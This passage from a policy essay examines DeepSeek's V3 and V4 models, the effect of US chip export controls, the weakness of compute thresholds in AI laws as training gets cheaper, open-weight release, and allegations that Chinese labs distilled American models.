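The looser rules led to fewer sales than one might expect, partly because China was pushing its companies to buy domestic chips. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero in 2026, and The Deep Dive reported that disagreements between the two governments over the terms of sale had stalled H20 deployments. But chips that the US had not approved were still arriving. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 report that large Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300s without intermediaries. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips."

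This is the weakest of the four premises. The US may be able to keep millions of chips out of China, as Amodei hoped, but it has not yet stuck to one policy long enough to show whether it can.

### The race and the phone call

The four premises are about whether export controls slow China down. They don't address why anyone should want to do so, and Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree on this.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead could become a lasting one. Amodei therefore thought well-enforced export controls were the most important factor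 in which outcome occurred.

Mowshowitz supported the export controls and said in late January 2025 that it would be a major mistake not to enforce them. But he called Amodei's rhetoric "rather alarming and deeply disappointing," because he took it as a call for America to race toward self-improving AI in order to dominate China. He also questioned treating the two countries as unified blocs, since several American companies might have such systems without acting together or obeying the government. He feared that panic over DeepSeek would lock the US into a race and make it abandon any attempt at safety that required sacrifice.

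In the December post, Mowshowitz had instead argued that V3 showed the need for the US and China to work together, because otherwise neither would have much control over how AI turned out. He wrote, "We urgently need to Pick Up the Phone," and called the alternative "The Great Race."

While the United States uses strong export controls to deny China a key technology, it is an unlikely partner, and Chinese leaders may see any offer of talks as another way to keep them behind. Controls can also get in the way of safety work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists safety evaluation among the uses of computing that scarcity limits in China.

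The two positions are still compatible. Rivals have often negotiated while restricting trade with each other, and the US can offer to relax its controls. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia sales to restart China's shipments of critical materials. So chips work as a bargaining tool, although in that case the US used them to get materials, not an agreement on AI. To use controls to promote cooperation, the US would have to say what China could do to have them relaxed. Mowshowitz did not suggest any terms, and without them his policy is hard to distinguish from Amodei's in practice.

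### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, two and a half years after the US closed the H800 gap. If controls work with a delay, their effects should be easier to see in V4 than in V3, and to some extent they are. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing limited V4's throughput, or how much text it could produce for users in a given time. This supports the first premise more directly than anything about V3's training does.

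V4 also came late. The Deep Dive reports that DeepSeek spent months rewriting the model's architecture to run on chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon. Before the release, SemiAnalysis had reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. DeepSeek does use Huawei chips to serve V4 to users, but accounts of the model's training conflict. The reports of a delay suggest that DeepSeek at least tried to train on Huawei chips. But in the minutes from later that year, Liang was only cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips, which would be odd if DeepSeek had already trained its main model on them.

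A delay of months looks like the kind of setback the third premise requires, but DeepSeek may have chosen to accept part of it. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said the main reason for buying them was to support a Chinese hardware industry. He thought the larger internet companies needed them more, since DeepSeek had other ways to get chips.

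According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If both estimates are roughly right, the gap has widened, as one would expect if the controls were starting to work. But the estimates come from people with different interests, and American companies were also spending far more than DeepSeek could have matched even without the controls. It is also unclear how much of V4's quality comes from distilling American models, which would let DeepSeek stay closer than its own chips allow.

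## What cheap training means for rules based on computing power

In the December post, Mowshowitz asked how governments could regulate models like V3 without affecting startups, if $5.5 million was enough to make one. He also asked whether anyone could still contain dangerous abilities when DeepSeek was determined to release its weights and the US had "essentially no leverage" over it. He first replied "Not so fast", because people still knew little about V3, and gave a fuller answer in January.

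Both questions bear on compute thresholds, which several laws on advanced AI use to decide which models they cover. A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will take before anyone can measure the model's abilities, and more computing has usually meant a more capable model. A high threshold also exempts small companies, which can't afford to reach it. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below all the main thresholds.

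| Rule | Threshold for a model | V3 as a share of it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 33% | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3% | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 3.3% and 5.6% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 3.3% and 5.6% | Amended before taking effect |
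| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3% | In force since January 2026 |

The EU requires developers of models above its computing threshold to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, and can change the threshold as methods improve. The American order required companies to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

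SB 1047 measured cost at average cloud prices, so its $100 million threshold can be compared with V3's $5.576 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill three months before V3 appeared, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. R1 is also below every threshold, since DeepSeek's successful runs for it added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours.

### Finding the leading models or containing an ability

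A government might use a compute threshold to identify the most capable current models, so that it can look for new dangers where they are likely to appear first. Or it might use one to keep a particular ability, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, away from anyone who hasn't taken precautions. Cheap training affects these two purposes very differently, though people arguing about DeepSeek often failed to distinguish them.

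Mowshowitz defended compute thresholds in late January by arguing that DeepSeek had not overturned the scaling laws, the observed pattern that more computing yields better models. DeepSeek had found ways to train more efficiently, he wrote, but the same methods with more computing would have produced a better model. American labs could copy the methods and apply them on a larger scale, so the biggest training runs would still produce the best models.

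This is a good argument if the aim is to find the leading models. It doesn't help with containing an ability, because a more efficient method lets a smaller developer reach the same ability without crossing the threshold, even if someone else has built something better by then. Mowshowitz had come close to saying so a week earlier, when he wrote that "the thresholds we must worry about are now lower". He thought this was a reason to do more, but that American politics ruled it out. The most that governments could realistically do was gather information, which only requires knowing who is training the largest models.

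A fixed compute threshold quickly stops covering the abilities it was meant to cover, because training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is less than V3 used.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of more efficient training methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements are scale-dependent, so they save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. An estimate based on leading models could overstate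 how fast costs fall for everyone else. But V3's run was large enough to benefit a great deal from mixture of experts.

Legislators would have to divide the threshold by about six every year to keep covering models of the same ability. They would soon be regulating training runs that cost a few million dollars, including those of the startups that a high threshold was meant to spare. This problem underlies the question in the December post, and Mowshowitz's defence of thresholds doesn't solve it.

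The writer Patrick McKenzie had suggested that if a model takes about 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could start planning one. Mowshowitz replied that at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try, because the engineers have to be the right ones, and Meta had spent far more than DeepSeek and got less for it. A shortage of talent may therefore limit the number of developers for a while after computing power no longer does, but a law can't easily set a threshold for talent.

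### Leading models below the line

By late 2026 there was evidence against thresholds even as a way to identify the leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as does the threshold in California's SB 53, so the two are comparable. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report with each new model above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic could release a leading model below that threshold without having to publish one.

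"Most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might now be enough to build a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 operations. He added that the danger depends on how much computing power the worrying abilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut that by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. Those numbers are guesses, and another year or two of similar progress would make them out of date.

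Mowshowitz was right that more computing power produces better models when the methods are the same. But methods differ between labs and change from year to year, so a lab with better methods can lead with a smaller training run. The EU's threshold would still cover a Claude model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A low enough threshold can therefore still cover the leading models, though it will also cover many others.

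Some laws now apply tests based on the company as well as the model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as does the amended RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027. Startups below that threshold avoid these duties however cheap training becomes. A revenue test also suits the AI industry because final training runs are a small part of its spending. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By comparison, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $170 million at V3's cost per operation.

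A revenue test can also miss a lab that gives its models away, because such a lab may earn very little. It would probably have exempted DeepSeek in 2024, as it exempts startups. California and New York require a company to meet both the revenue test and the compute threshold, so a rich company that never trained a model above 10^26 operations would be exempt too.

Another idea is to measure the model directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs limit themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A limit on loss does not weaken when training gets cheaper, because it applies to how well the model predicts text rather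 than how much computing power was used to train it. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so V3 and R1, which were built from the same pretrained model, would get the same score.

Any computing threshold written into a statute would also become outdated quickly. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

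### Releasing V3 meant releasing R1

Mowshowitz's most important addition in January 2025 was an argument about what a lab gives away when it releases a base model, one that has been through pre-training only. It runs as follows:

1. Turning V3 into R1 was cheap. He relied on an estimate of $2 million to $3 million from Anthropic's Claude, and thought that doing the same to Claude Sonnet might cost $4 million to $6 million.
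2. DeepSeek had published both the method and R1 itself, which other developers could use to produce training examples.
3. Within a year or two, many companies would therefore be able to turn any good base model into a reasoning model.
4. Anyone can also strip out a model's safety training once they have its weights, and nobody can recall the weights.
5. Whoever releases a base model is thus in effect releasing a reasoning version of it without safeguards.

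DeepSeek later reported that R1's successful runs cost $294,000, which strengthens the first step. DeepSeek's work with smaller models supports the third. It had fine-tuned models from Meta and Alibaba on about 800,000 examples written with R1's help, and they became good at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own. Mowshowitz also cited a test by the researcher Alex Dimakis in which a model trained on just 17,000 examples beat an early version of o1.

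The argument shows that a cheap reasoning version will exist, but not that it will be as good as the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and a company with a few million dollars can't match that. R1 was also much better than V3 at mathematics but little better on METR's long tasks.

Regulators therefore have to judge an open model by what someone could turn it into for a few million dollars, as well as by what it can do at release. Counting the extra computing power doesn't help, because adding 5% will rarely push a model over a threshold.

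Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has long worked on AI policy, went further in *Import AI 397* and concluded that the spread of AI was now guaranteed. He pointed out that controlling chips and electricity had never been enough, because a rival could also learn from the chains of thought that a reasoning model writes. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, but once R1's weights were public, anyone could generate such examples without limit, and Clark considered those controls "moot".

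Mowshowitz was right about abilities at R1's level. His conclusion applies less to later models, because a developer can still decide not to release one. Much therefore depends on whether labs like DeepSeek stay open. Liang had said in an interview that DeepSeek would not close its models because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. Mowshowitz focused on the word "first" and suspected that the policy might change once the ecosystem existed, as it had at OpenAI.

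### What a government can still do

The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, argued that DeepSeek had doomed any attempt to make AI safer by using American law to slow its development. Reporting duties and legal liability impose costs only on AI companies within reach of that law. Smith argued that China would not copy the rules and would use the delay to take the lead. He still favoured export controls, and suggested that the government pay for safety research and monitoring.

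This argument is persuasive against rules that really do delay American models. It is much weaker against a duty to report, which costs very little compared with a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Smith doesn't estimate how much delay such a duty would cause. Experience since then doesn't support him either, because California has enforced SB 53 for most of a year and American labs still lead. But the law requires little, so this is weak evidence about stricter ones.

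Governments can act against the people who use a foreign lab's models, even if they can't recall the weights. In January 2025, Mowshowitz considered what would happen if the US and the EU made it illegal to host a particular open model, though he did not want them to. Companies, research labs, cloud providers and most individuals would stop. Determined criminals would not, and a ban would not stop a model capable enough to cause harm on its own. The threat of losing American and European customers might also influence a lab before it releases a model, but only if the lab cares about those customers.

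### How much V3 owed to other models

Distillation raises a different problem, because a developer can gain ability from a model that someone else paid to train. When the researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was, it answered GPT-4 five times. Mowshowitz took this as a sign of poor data filtering, not proof of distillation, since the internet contains a lot of text in which an AI calls itself GPT-4. Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, sometimes claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

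In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, Ball (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same behavior and thought it very likely that V3 had trained on OpenAI's outputs. A news report that Smith quoted gave a better clue. It said Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's paid interface in the autumn of 2024. Guo and colleagues later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said that DeepSeek had not added such text on purpose.

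In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale "since at least late 2024", which is when DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek was one of six companies they accused, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the alleged methods included sending requests by many routes to get around restrictions and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

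China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's own technology. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies used too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Calling the technique common and neutral does not rule out that the companies used it. None of this establishes how much V3 itself gained from distillation.

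Prices suggest that DeepSeek could have bought only a small part of V3's pre-training data from Claude Sonnet. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would have cost $222 million at Sonnet's price of $15 per million, about 40 times the price of V3's training run. Post-training data would have cost far less. If each of 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, they would cost $60,000 in total.

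A follower still has to pay for pre-training, but can get much of what comes afterwards almost for free. If V3 did learn from American models, its $5.576 million is the cost of catching up with abilities that others had already paid to develop, and does not show that DeepSeek could have developed them first for the same money. Mowshowitz quoted a Chinese discussion in which participants guessed that "chasers" need a tenth of the computing power that pioneers do.

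That is reassuring for a government that wants to find the leading models, because the pioneer's training run will usually be the larger one. But it is bad news for containing an ability, since the pioneer may obey every rule while a follower copies the result below the threshold. New York's legislators tried to address this in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. V3's run cost slightly more than that, but GPT-4o probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a model distilled from it would not have counted. A project on the scale of R1, at $294,000, would not have been covered whatever model it learned from.
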